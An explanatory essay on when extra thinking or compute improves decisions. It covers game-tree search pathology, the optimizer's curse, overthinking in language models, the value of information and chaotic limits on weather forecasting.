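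Results for successive models suggest that gains from longer thinking do level off, but at a point that depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in AISI's tests levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving up to larger token budgets. AISI also found that time horizons on its hacking exercises rose about 60% faster across successive frontier models with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A chart of one model's returns can therefore go out of date within months, usually because newer models gain more from large budgets.

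The choice of measure matters here, as it does in chess. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The other wants the agent to complete the longest task it can at a tolerable rate of error. The first engineer's measure has a ceiling, so as computing gets cheaper, a modest budget will eventually do almost as well as a huge one. The second engineer can benefit from a larger budget indefinitely.

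Even when returns diminish steeply, another doubling of compute can be worth buying, because current prices are low compared with the value of some of the work. In the physics test, doubling the compute would cost another $2.33 per problem for Astra and $0.75 for DeepSeek. Astra has one problem left to solve, so the doubling could raise its score by at most two percentage points and would pay for itself only if a solution were worth more than about $117. DeepSeek has 23 problems left, and if the doubling raised its score by two points, it would pay for itself if a solution were worth $37. A day of an expert's time costs more than either amount, so both purchases could be worthwhile if the extra tokens did solve another problem. That is doubtful for Astra, since agents that used more than 20 times as many tokens also failed to solve its remaining problem.

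## When does more thinking make decisions worse?

Thinking that uses no time or resources should never make an agent's decisions worse on average, because the agent can always keep its original choice. Yet some game programs choose worse moves when they search further, and some language models get easy questions wrong only when they reason at length.

The argument that free thinking cannot hurt is short. A computation has several possible results, and after each one the agent takes the action with the highest expected value given that result. This action does at least as well, in expectation, as the one the agent would have taken without thinking. Averaging over the results gives:

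*average of [max U(a) after the result] ≥ max of [average U(a)]*

The argument assumes that the agent knows how much to trust the result. Suppose an agent is choosing between A, which is worth 10, and B, which it expects to be worth 9, give or take 2. A calculation with a typical error of 5 then estimates B's value at 12. Since the calculation is much less reliable than the agent's original estimate, B's expected value rises only to about 9.4, and the agent should still take A. An agent that treats 12 as B's true value switches to B and does worse on average.

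### Deeper search in a random game

A search program works backwards from the scores at the ends of the lines it examines. It takes the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's, which gives each available move a backed-up value. Around 1980, two researchers independently discovered that this procedure can make the scores less reliable. Don Beal analysed it with a simple mathematical model and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology*, was surprised to find that the backed-up values were somewhat less trustworthy than the scores they came from. The other researcher, Dana Nau, called the effect pathology, meaning a fall in decision quality when a search looks further ahead.

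Nau (1982) demonstrated the effect in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, using a game that Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. The board is a grid in which each square independently has a 38% chance of holding a one and otherwise holds a zero. The first player discards the left or right half of the board, the second discards the top or bottom half of what remains, and so on until one square is left. If it holds a one, the player who moved last wins.

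Nau's program scored a position by counting its ones. Nau tested it on positions with 14 moves to go in which one of the two available moves wins and the other loses. The program chose correctly 60.1% of the time when it looked one move ahead, 54.2% when it looked ten moves ahead and 50.1% when it looked twelve moves ahead, which is no better than choosing at random. It was always right when it looked 13 moves ahead, because the count determines the winner when only one move remains.

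An invented example shows how the errors build up. Every position offers two moves, and at every ply 62% of positions are wins for the player whose turn it is. The program's evaluation function misjudges a random 10% of positions. As in Pearl's game, neighbouring positions are unrelated.

A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. The program recognizes this only if it judges both positions correctly, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). So it misjudges 19% of lost positions when it looks one ply ahead, compared with 10% when it scores them directly. It misjudges only 7% of won positions, because it has to miss every winning move to do so, and sometimes it misses the winning move but mistakes the losing move for a winning one, so it still judges the position correctly. Overall, its error rate rises from 10% to 11.7%. The next ply starts from these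 worse judgements, so the error rate keeps growing.

| Plies searched | Right choice when only one of two moves wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 8 | 70% |
| 10 | 63% |

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite family of games, the quality of a program's decisions approaches that of random choice as it searches deeper. The moves increasingly get the same backed-up value, so the program has to choose between them at random.

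This does not contradict the argument about free thinking. In the invented case, the program replaced a judgement that was right 90% of the time with a worse one. If it had kept both and weighed them by their reliability, the deeper search could not have made its decisions worse.

### Why chess programs mostly escape

In chess, a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, because one move changes little of the board. Nau tested whether this matters by changing how the board in Pearl's game is set up, while keeping the rules and the evaluation function the same. In the new version, each move adds or subtracts a point at random, and a final square holds a one if the moves leading to it have a positive total. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar values.

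| Plies searched, 14 moves from the end | Right choice, unrelated positions | Right choice, related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

Deeper search can also help because it reaches positions nearer the end of the game, which may be easier to judge. In the invented case, small errors grow by about 24% per ply, so the evaluation function's error rate would have to fall by about a fifth per ply to compensate. In Pearl's game, the count of ones gets more accurate nearer the end, but too slowly at first. Its error rate falls by about 4% from 14 moves before the end to 13, and by 35% from five moves to four. This fits Nau's finding that deeper search tended to help when no more than seven moves remained. Nau doubted that this explanation applied to chess, where the evaluation functions of the time were notoriously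 poor in the endgame.

Real games also differ from Pearl's in that they can end at almost any point. When a chess search finds a forced checkmate, the value it assigns to that line is exact, however bad its evaluation function is. Abramson (1985) argued in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* that pathology arises because every line in the artificial games reaches a win at the same depth.

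In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle where looking further ahead led to worse decisions. In simulations, they linked the effect to having many moves per turn, weakly related neighbouring positions and an evaluation function with few distinct scores. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that any game both players can win should contain some regions where searching deeper makes decisions worse. They modified the search to detect such regions and stop there, which improved its decisions.

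### When a program averages instead

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, usually values a move by the average result of the lines of play explored after it. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested the method on artificial games. In these games, every winning position has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with an adjustable probability called the critical rate. For each setting, they generated 500 games and let the search examine between 10 and 100,000 positions.

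At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices in every setting tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest when there were many moves to choose from and the program spread its effort evenly among them. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that the effect can occur with a perfect evaluation function if the critical rate is 1 and the program explores evenly enough. Suppose every position has two moves. One ply after the winning move, all the positions are wins for the player, compared with half after the losing move. That gap of 50 percentage points halves with each further ply, to 25, then 12.5, and so on. Most positions in a broad, deep search are far from the starting point, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal.

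The critical rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled. Chess programs can still benefit from this kind of search, partly because they concentrate on promising moves, and Alsakka's did benefit over four doublings. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications.

### Choosing the option with the luckiest estimate

Bulitko and colleagues showed in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (2003) that looking further ahead can also mislead an agent that has no opponent and is only finding a route. This pathology can occur even if the agent never overestimates the distance and its estimates are consistent with one another. According to *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005), both properties affect the pathology, and consistency matters more. *Thinking Too Much* investigates the problem on maps from commercial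 computer games, where a character has to start moving before a full search could finish.

An agent without an opponent can still go wrong by choosing the option with the highest estimated value out of many. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is more likely than the others to be a large overestimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

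Suppose an agent has an option that it knows is worth 60. It can also examine new options, whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Its estimate of each new option has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20. The agent can correct for the curse by shrinking each estimate towards the average:

*corrected estimate = average + s² / (s² + e²) × (estimate − average)*

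Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In this case the multiplier is 100/500, or one fifth, so an estimate of 80 becomes 56. The agent should therefore prefer a new option to the known one only if the new option's estimate is above 100.

| New options examined | Average of the highest estimate | Value obtained, trusting the estimates | Value obtained, shrinking them |
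|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 84 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| 100 | 106 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| 1,000 | 122 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

An agent that trusts its estimates does worse after examining ten options than after examining none. It expects about 84 from the option it picks but gets 57. It does better than it would have without looking only after examining many more options, when the highest estimate is so high that the option probably is good. An agent that shrinks its estimates never does worse by examining options, as the argument about free thinking implies, but it gains very little from the first ten.

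When every estimate is equally unreliable, shrinking keeps the new options in the same order and changes only how they compare with the known option. When some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinking can also change the order. With the same average and spread of true values, an estimate of 70 with a typical error of 5 shrinks to 66, and an estimate of 75 with a typical error of 20 shrinks to 55, so the agent should take the first. The correction works only if the agent has a good idea of the average, the spread and the size of its errors, which takes experience with similar choices.

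### Imperfect judges

Many tasks have no perfect checker, so another model has to judge the answers from repeated attempts, and it sometimes accepts a wrong one. More attempts also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt for half the problems in a set, and no chance for the rest. It has no information about which problems it can solve. A judge accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the model submits the first answer the judge accepts. A correct submission earns $100 and a wrong one loses $100.

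The first attempt is worth $3.10 on average. Each rejection makes it more likely that the model cannot solve the problem, in which case another attempt only adds the risk that the judge will accept a wrong answer. After 14 rejections, a further attempt loses money on average, even if computing is free. A model that continues until the judge accepts something will eventually submit a wrong answer to every problem it cannot solve.

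Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI saw a similar pattern in 2021 with school arithmetic problems. They trained one model to write answers and another to pick the best. Accuracy rose as the number of candidate answers increased to about 400, then began to fall. The researchers suggested that a larger search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the second model rated highly.

### Language models that talk themselves out of the right answer

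Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps, so that it wastes compute or lowers accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to find out when it lowers accuracy. They compared different lengths of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked a model for longer or shorter reasoning, or changed its effort setting. In the natural tests, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

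One task begins with the statement that you have an apple and an orange and ends with the question of how many fruits you have, so the answer is always two. The text in between is irrelevant, and consists of statements about probability or computer code.

| Task | Model | Test | Accuracy as reasoning got longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Both | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% |
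| Counting, with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | Natural | Fell from 70% to 30% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | OpenAI o3 | Controlled | Rose |
| Logic puzzles | All three | Natural | Fell |

The written reasoning shows how the models went wrong. They often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them. When a question resembled a famous paradox, they tended to apply its complicated solution instead of answering the trivial question. On the logic puzzles, the longest answers were full of repeated checks and second-guessing.

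Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which was the best predictor. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students largely fixed the problem, because it could check its ideas against real cases.

Accuracy stayed high on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one that contains irrelevant information. In the grades task, Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning when it had no examples, and most models' accuracy changed little when they had examples. In the controlled tests on logic puzzles, Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered. Gema and colleagues were looking for tasks that would expose the problem, so their results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does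 so in ordinary use. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

### Is the length to blame?

Long answers are often wrong because hard questions call for more reasoning and are also easier to get wrong. In tests by Laber and colleagues, longer lists of numbers led to both longer answers and more failures. They also cite several studies in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, which suggests that an intermediate length is best.

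A simple model shows why there might be one and how easily it can mislead. Suppose a model divides a problem into n steps. With too few steps, each one is too difficult, and with too many, small slips accumulate. Let its accuracy be:

*accuracy = e^−(D/n + 0.01n)*

D is the difficulty of the problem. If D is 4, accuracy peaks at 67% with 20 steps and falls to 43% with either 5 or 80. If D is 16, accuracy peaks at 45% with 40 steps. A comparison of the two problems would show that the longer answers were less accurate, even though both had the ideal length and shortening the answers to the harder problem would make them less accurate still.

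To find out whether longer reasoning makes answers worse, researchers must therefore compare answers to the same question. The natural tests by Gema and colleagues do this, but the mistake could be causing the length, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more as it tries to resolve the confusion. The controlled tests are better evidence because the researchers changed the length themselves. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting tasks fell in those tests too, so longer reasoning probably caused some of its errors. DeepSeek R1's much larger fall appeared only in the natural tests.

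In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. On graduate-level science questions and software tasks, they split the attempts at each problem into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves had similar accuracy, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half.

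Accuracy on the science questions rose when the models had larger reasoning budgets, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. On these tasks, an unusually long answer was a sign of inconsistency, but allowing more reasoning still helped.

Models also use the wrong amount of reasoning for some questions. In one example from *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens on a question about squaring than on a longer question that included it, and was less accurate on the shorter one. Most of the ten models tested wrote more as problems got harder. But when the researchers joined two unrelated questions, the length of the reasoning was often far from the sum of the lengths for each question alone. Training models to reduce this gap generally improved their accuracy, which suggests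 that poor allocation of effort is part of the problem.

### Which losses can an agent avoid?

An agent that makes the same kind of decision many times can measure how well it does with different amounts of thinking. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting these results before relying on a search program. If the program's moves are best when it searches 100 positions, it can stop there. This works for repeated tasks whose results the agent can check, but for an unusual decision the agent may have no results to measure.

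Better ways of selecting answers can reduce some language-model errors. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answer probabilities from up to 32 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at the same question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. In 2025, Michael Hassid and colleagues proposed a related method that starts several attempts at once, stops when the first few finish and takes a vote among those. Neither method helps much with actions an agent cannot undo, such as sending a payment.

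Voting can even make a consistent error worse. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model makes independent attempts at it.

| Attempts in the vote | Question the model gets right 60% of the time | Question it gets right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If the two kinds of question are equally common, voting leaves average accuracy at 50%, however many attempts the model makes. The model could avoid the loss by voting only on the first kind, but its own answers do not show which kind a question is. Only an outside check, such as a test, a worked example or a differently trained model, can reveal an error that every attempt shares.

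An agent can own more compute without using it. If it knows when to stop thinking, an extra computer is worth at least zero before subtracting its price, even when overthinking is possible. In Pearl's game with 14 moves to go, such an agent would search one ply and gain nothing from a computer that let it search up to twelve. A computer twice as fast as that one would let it search 13 plies and choose correctly every time.

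## When is the limit missing information rather than missing computation?

A computer fast enough to search Pearl's game to the end always chooses correctly, because the visible board and the rules provide all the information it needs. The same is true of chess in principle. The position and the rules determine which moves are best against perfect play, so a player who fails to find one lacks only computation.

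Suppose a bridge player needs to know which of two opponents holds the missing queen. By working through the bids and the cards played so far, the player might raise the chance of guessing right from 50% to 65%. After that the evidence is used up, so another hour of thought won't help, and the player would have to see the card to do better.

### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

In the simplest case, an agent wins $100 for calling a coin toss correctly and nothing otherwise. It knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and that the tosses are independent. Its best policy is to call heads every time, which earns $70 per toss on average.

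The agent does worse if it calls heads on a random 70% of tosses and tails on the rest, as people often do in experiments. It is then right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A little thought is therefore worth $12 per toss to an agent that starts with this policy, but once the agent always calls heads, more computing power adds nothing.

The gap between what an agent gets and what it would get if it knew everything has two parts:

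*Total gap = (best decision on present evidence − actual decision) + (decision with all the facts − best decision on present evidence)*

The first bracket is the most that computation can add, and the second is the most that new information can add. For the agent with the bad policy, they are $12 and $30. In chess against a perfect opponent, the second is zero.

### What a fact is worth

The second bracket is the value of perfect information. In the earlier example of actions A and B, the agent could find the truth by analysis, so this value limited what computing was worth. Analysis can't reveal the truth about the coin, so in that example this value limits what observing is worth.

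The concept of the value of information dates from around 1960, and its founders defined it in slightly different ways. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Robert Schlaifer (1959) defined it as the expected gain in money, Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) as the expected gain in utility, and Ronald Howard (1967) as the most the decision-maker should pay for the information. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses Howard's definition, in which the value is the price that leaves the decision-maker indifferent between buying the information and going without it.

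For an agent that values every dollar equally, the definitions give the same value for knowing the result of the toss, $30. An agent that dislikes risk may pay more. If it owns $100 and its utility is the square root of its wealth, it should pay up to about $33.60, because the information also removes the risk of winning nothing.

Real observations are rarely perfect, but the value of perfect information is still useful because it is an upper bound on the expected gain from any new information, as *Value of Information* (2017) explains. The table shows what various detectors would be worth to the coin-caller if each gives a reading before the call and is equally reliable for heads and tails.

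| What the agent has | Correct calls | Gain per toss over always calling heads |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing, no detector | 70% | $0 |
| Detector that is right 65% of the time | 70% | $0 |
| Detector that is right 80% of the time | 80% | $10 |
| Detector that is right 90% of the time | 90% | $20 |
| Perfect detector | 100% | $30 |

The 65% detector is worthless on its own because it can't change the agent's call. Even when it indicates tails, heads is still more likely, at 56%. But two such detectors, like the two checks on the chess sacrifice, have value as a pair. If their errors are independent, they are worth about $4 together, because when both indicate tails, the chance of tails is 60% and the agent should switch.

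### Forecasting a chaotic system

Forecasting a chaotic system takes both computation and information. A forecaster who knows the equations may need a large computer to solve them, but the initial measurements still limit the forecast's accuracy, because small differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

If an error grows as e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, the forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. That happens after:

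*T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)*

Halving the initial error extends the forecast horizon by the time an error takes to double, (ln 2)/λ. If errors double every five days and the user can tolerate an error eight times the initial one, the forecast is useful for 15 days. Extending it to 30 days requires an initial error 1/8 as large, and 60 days requires one 1/512 as large. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes this as logarithmic returns to reducing the initial uncertainty.

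In the real atmosphere, better measurements may extend forecasts by less than the formula implies. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones. Better measurements confine the initial error to smaller features, where it grows faster, so each halving of the error adds less forecast time than the last. The table compares the two kinds of growth using invented numbers. In the last column, the first halving adds two days and each later one adds half as much as the one before.

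| Initial error | Horizon if errors always grow at one rate | Horizon if smaller errors grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1/2 | 12 days | 12 days |
| 1/4 | 14 days | 13 days |
| 1/8 | 16 days | 13.5 days |
| 1/1,024 | 30 days | just under 14 days |

If errors grow at a single rate, a forecaster who can keep improving the measurements can look as far ahead as they like, though the improvement needed rises steeply with the length of the forecast. In the last column, even nearly perfect measurements would not extend the forecast past 14 days.

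More computing power helps up to a point, as the five-field comparison found for temperature forecasts. A faster computer can use a finer grid, which reduces the errors that the calculation introduces. It can also better estimate the current state of the atmosphere from scattered readings, but it can't recover a gust of wind that left no trace in those readings.

### Is there a two-week limit on weather forecasts?

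According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), the limit of about two weeks on detailed weather forecasts comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though many people credit it to Lorenz. The report found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates of the limit are similar or somewhat longer. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues calculated that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would make forecasts useful to about 15 days outside the tropics. In simulations that start two copies of a detailed model from almost identical states, errors level off after about 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

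The limit applies to day-to-day weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) points out that slowly changing conditions, such as sea temperature, soil moisture and snow cover, remain predictable for weeks or months. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to expect a wet month without knowing which days will be wet.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they gave GraphCast a record of the atmosphere at that moment and had it forecast the following days. They compared the forecast with what happened, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times.

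The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting states to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones were at five, and by a common standard they stayed useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly.

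However, the experiment used the later weather to choose the starting state, which is a powerful advantage in a chaotic system. For example, we can generate a sequence of heads and tails by repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole part each time. Before each doubling, we record heads if the number is at least one half and tails otherwise. Some starting number will reproduce any record of 30 coin tosses exactly, because its first 30 binary digits can match the tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, but finding that number afterwards doesn't make coins predictable.

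Vonich and Hakim have some answers to this worry. The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to match, so it couldn't reproduce just any weather. On average, the adjustments strengthen the main circulation of air in the tropics, which makes physical sense. The adjusted states also reduced the four-day error of a different neural network, Pangu-Weather, by 21%. GraphCast's own error fell by 62%, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's particular faults.

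A forecaster doesn't have the later weather when making a forecast. Without it, the easiest part of the adjustment to use is the average over all the cases, but adding that average to the ordinary starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find the better starting states in time to use them. Until someone does, the practical limit remains about the same.

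GraphCast may also measure the true limit poorly. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that tiny errors grow very rapidly in physics-based simulations but not in neural weather models. The paper attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast features. The models learn only the average effect of those features on the large-scale weather, so errors grow more slowly in the models than we would expect in the atmosphere.

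They tested the explanation on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables forecast them well. One trained on everything, at the finest time step, reproduced the rapid error growth but made forecasts about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its version that moves forward 24 hours at a time was useful for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time was useful for 2.0. (The hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, which also gives its own mistakes more chances to build up.)

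More information therefore made these forecasters worse, which could not happen to an ideal forecaster. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) calls for stronger physical constraints in future models, whereas Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether forecasters would want such constraints if they reduced accuracy.

### How much can an agent learn from what it already has?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence could do almost anything. A chaotic system, they write, "offers diminishing returns to intelligence", because most detailed predictions about it are impossible and plans can't rely on them. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They also say nobody yet knows how far chaos in single neurons affects what a person does.

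A commenter in the thread *superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. A farmer can insure a crop against hail without knowing when it will fall. Heninger and Johnson accept part of this, noting that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its course is not. Their argument is strongest for an agent that can reach its goal only with one particular detailed forecast.

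*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists several limits on even a very intelligent system. Cells grow and animals age at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner. A powerful AI could also predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, only slightly further ahead than people can.

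Amodei nonetheless expects large gains from intelligence in biology, and estimates that more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries at least ten times faster. One piece of evidence is that many discoveries came long after they were possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes, at least partly because they hadn't thought about it enough.

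Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, goes much further in his short story *That Alien Message*. A civilization full of geniuses receives a few million bits from the stars and has ten years to study them before the next batch arrives. After a handful of batches, it has worked out the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny fraction of the information in what they see. In the best-known passage, he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

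Yudkowsky accepts that an agent can't expect a single bit to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Starting from a billion equally likely possibilities, an agent that rules out half with each one-bit observation needs about 30 observations to find the right one. A less capable agent that rules out a quarter each time needs about 72. In this example, better thinking more than halves the amount of data needed, but it can't reduce that amount below about 30 observations.

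*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* argues that most of the bits in a video are irrelevant to that question. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder, so a webcam can't reveal the attraction. More frames soon stop helping, because the 21st shows little that the first 20 did not. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with heavy lead balls and shield it from draughts. The essay's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made without any law of gravitation.

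One of the replies defends Yudkowsky by arguing that general relativity might be the simpler theory to a mind that was good enough at mathematics, so the theory wouldn't need special evidence to be worth considering. This is a fair defence of the passage as worded, because the superintelligence in it only considers the theory and doesn't confirm it. But a hypothesis that an agent can't tell apart from a hundred others is much less useful for deciding how to act than one it has tested.

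The AI researcher François Chollet offers a way to combine these views. In remarks quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. In the terms used here, the ratio is how much of the value in the available evidence an agent obtains. Yudkowsky thinks people are nowhere near the bound, while Chollet thinks the smartest people are fairly close. How close people are surely differs between subjects.

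### Proteins and world events

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For many proteins, the sequence largely determines the shape, so predicting the shape is mostly a problem of computation, though for decades it was an extremely hard one. Measuring a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in the field's main blind test, close to the accuracy of many laboratory measurements.

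This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because the answer was already in the protein sequences and most researchers could not extract it. But AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over five decades. Computation replaced many new measurements by making much better use of existing data, but AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

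Missing facts limit forecasts of elections, wars and prices far more than missing computation does. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues tested language models on questions from forecasting websites. A model working from memory scored about 0.21. A system that searched for recent news, and whose model had extra training in forecasting, scored 0.18. The combined forecasts of the websites' users scored 0.15. Part of the system's improvement over the model working from memory came from better information.

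Later models have done better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores on its own set of questions of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. If the trend continued, the institute expected models to draw level around late 2026. (The two sets of questions differ, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2024.)

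Nobody knows the best possible score for forecasting world events, so matching the best human forecasters would not show how close anyone is to the limit. The limit is known for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who correctly gives that probability has an average Brier score of 0.21, and no amount of intelligence will lower it. The steady improvement of language models shows that earlier ones had not reached the limit for world events, and that the superforecasters' score is not obviously the limit.

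### When better thinking makes observations more valuable

Computation and information can each make the other more useful. Suppose the coin-caller can buy a high-speed camera that films the toss and a computer fast enough to analyse the footage before the call is due. With both, the caller is right 90% of the time.

| Expected winnings per toss | No camera | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| No fast computer | $70 | $70 |
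| Fast computer | $70 | $90 |

Neither the camera nor the computer is worth anything alone, but together they are worth $20 a toss. If the agent already has the computer, adding the camera is worth the full $20. Economists call such goods complements. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

Information can also substitute for computing. If the bridge player sees the queen, she no longer needs to infer its location from the bids. An accurate measurement of a protein's shape makes it unnecessary to predict that shape with a program. Cheap computing therefore lowers the value of measurements that an agent could now predict, but raises the value of raw data that need analysis.

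Suppose a research project requires ten weeks of thinking and 15 experiments, each of which takes two weeks and has to wait for the one before. The project takes 40 weeks. An agent that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 31 weeks, and one that thinks instantly still needs 30. If the first agent's extra thinking also lets it choose experiments so well that five are enough, it finishes in 11 weeks. Amodei expects intelligence to reduce the need for experiments in this way, and argues that over time agents will increasingly use intelligence to get around the other limits.

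Once the project is down to 11 weeks, the agent spends only one of them thinking. Unlimited computing would save at most that week, while a laboratory that ran each experiment in one week would save five weeks. An agent in this position has more reason to seek laboratory equipment or access to someone else's data than another processor.

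## Is a better method of thinking worth more than extra compute?

An agent can also make better decisions with the processors it already has by improving its method of thinking. One way to measure an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the agent would have to multiply its compute to do as well with the old method.

### Giving an old program more time

The Stockfish project measured this gain in chess by playing Stockfish 14, from 2021, against Stockfish 17, from 2024, and giving the older version extra time. The games began from openings that favored one side.

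| Stockfish 14's time, relative to Stockfish 17's | Stockfish 17's lead when it had 10 seconds per game | Its lead when it had 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 Elo | 164 Elo |
| 4 times | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times | −18 | 46 |

In the fast games, the older program needed about six times as much time to match the newer one. In the slower games, it was still 46 points behind with eight times as much. The last doubling of its time had gained it 42 points, so it would need roughly one more doubling, to about 16 times as much, to catch up.

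The newer program's lead at equal time was almost the same at both speeds. The compute-equivalent gain differs because extra time adds less in slow games:

*Compute-equivalent gain = 2^(rating gain from the new method / rating gain per doubling of compute)*

A method that adds 160 points is worth 4 times the compute if doubling the compute adds 80 points, 16 times if it adds 40, and 256 times if it adds 20. A large compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean that the method is very good, or only that extra compute no longer adds many points.

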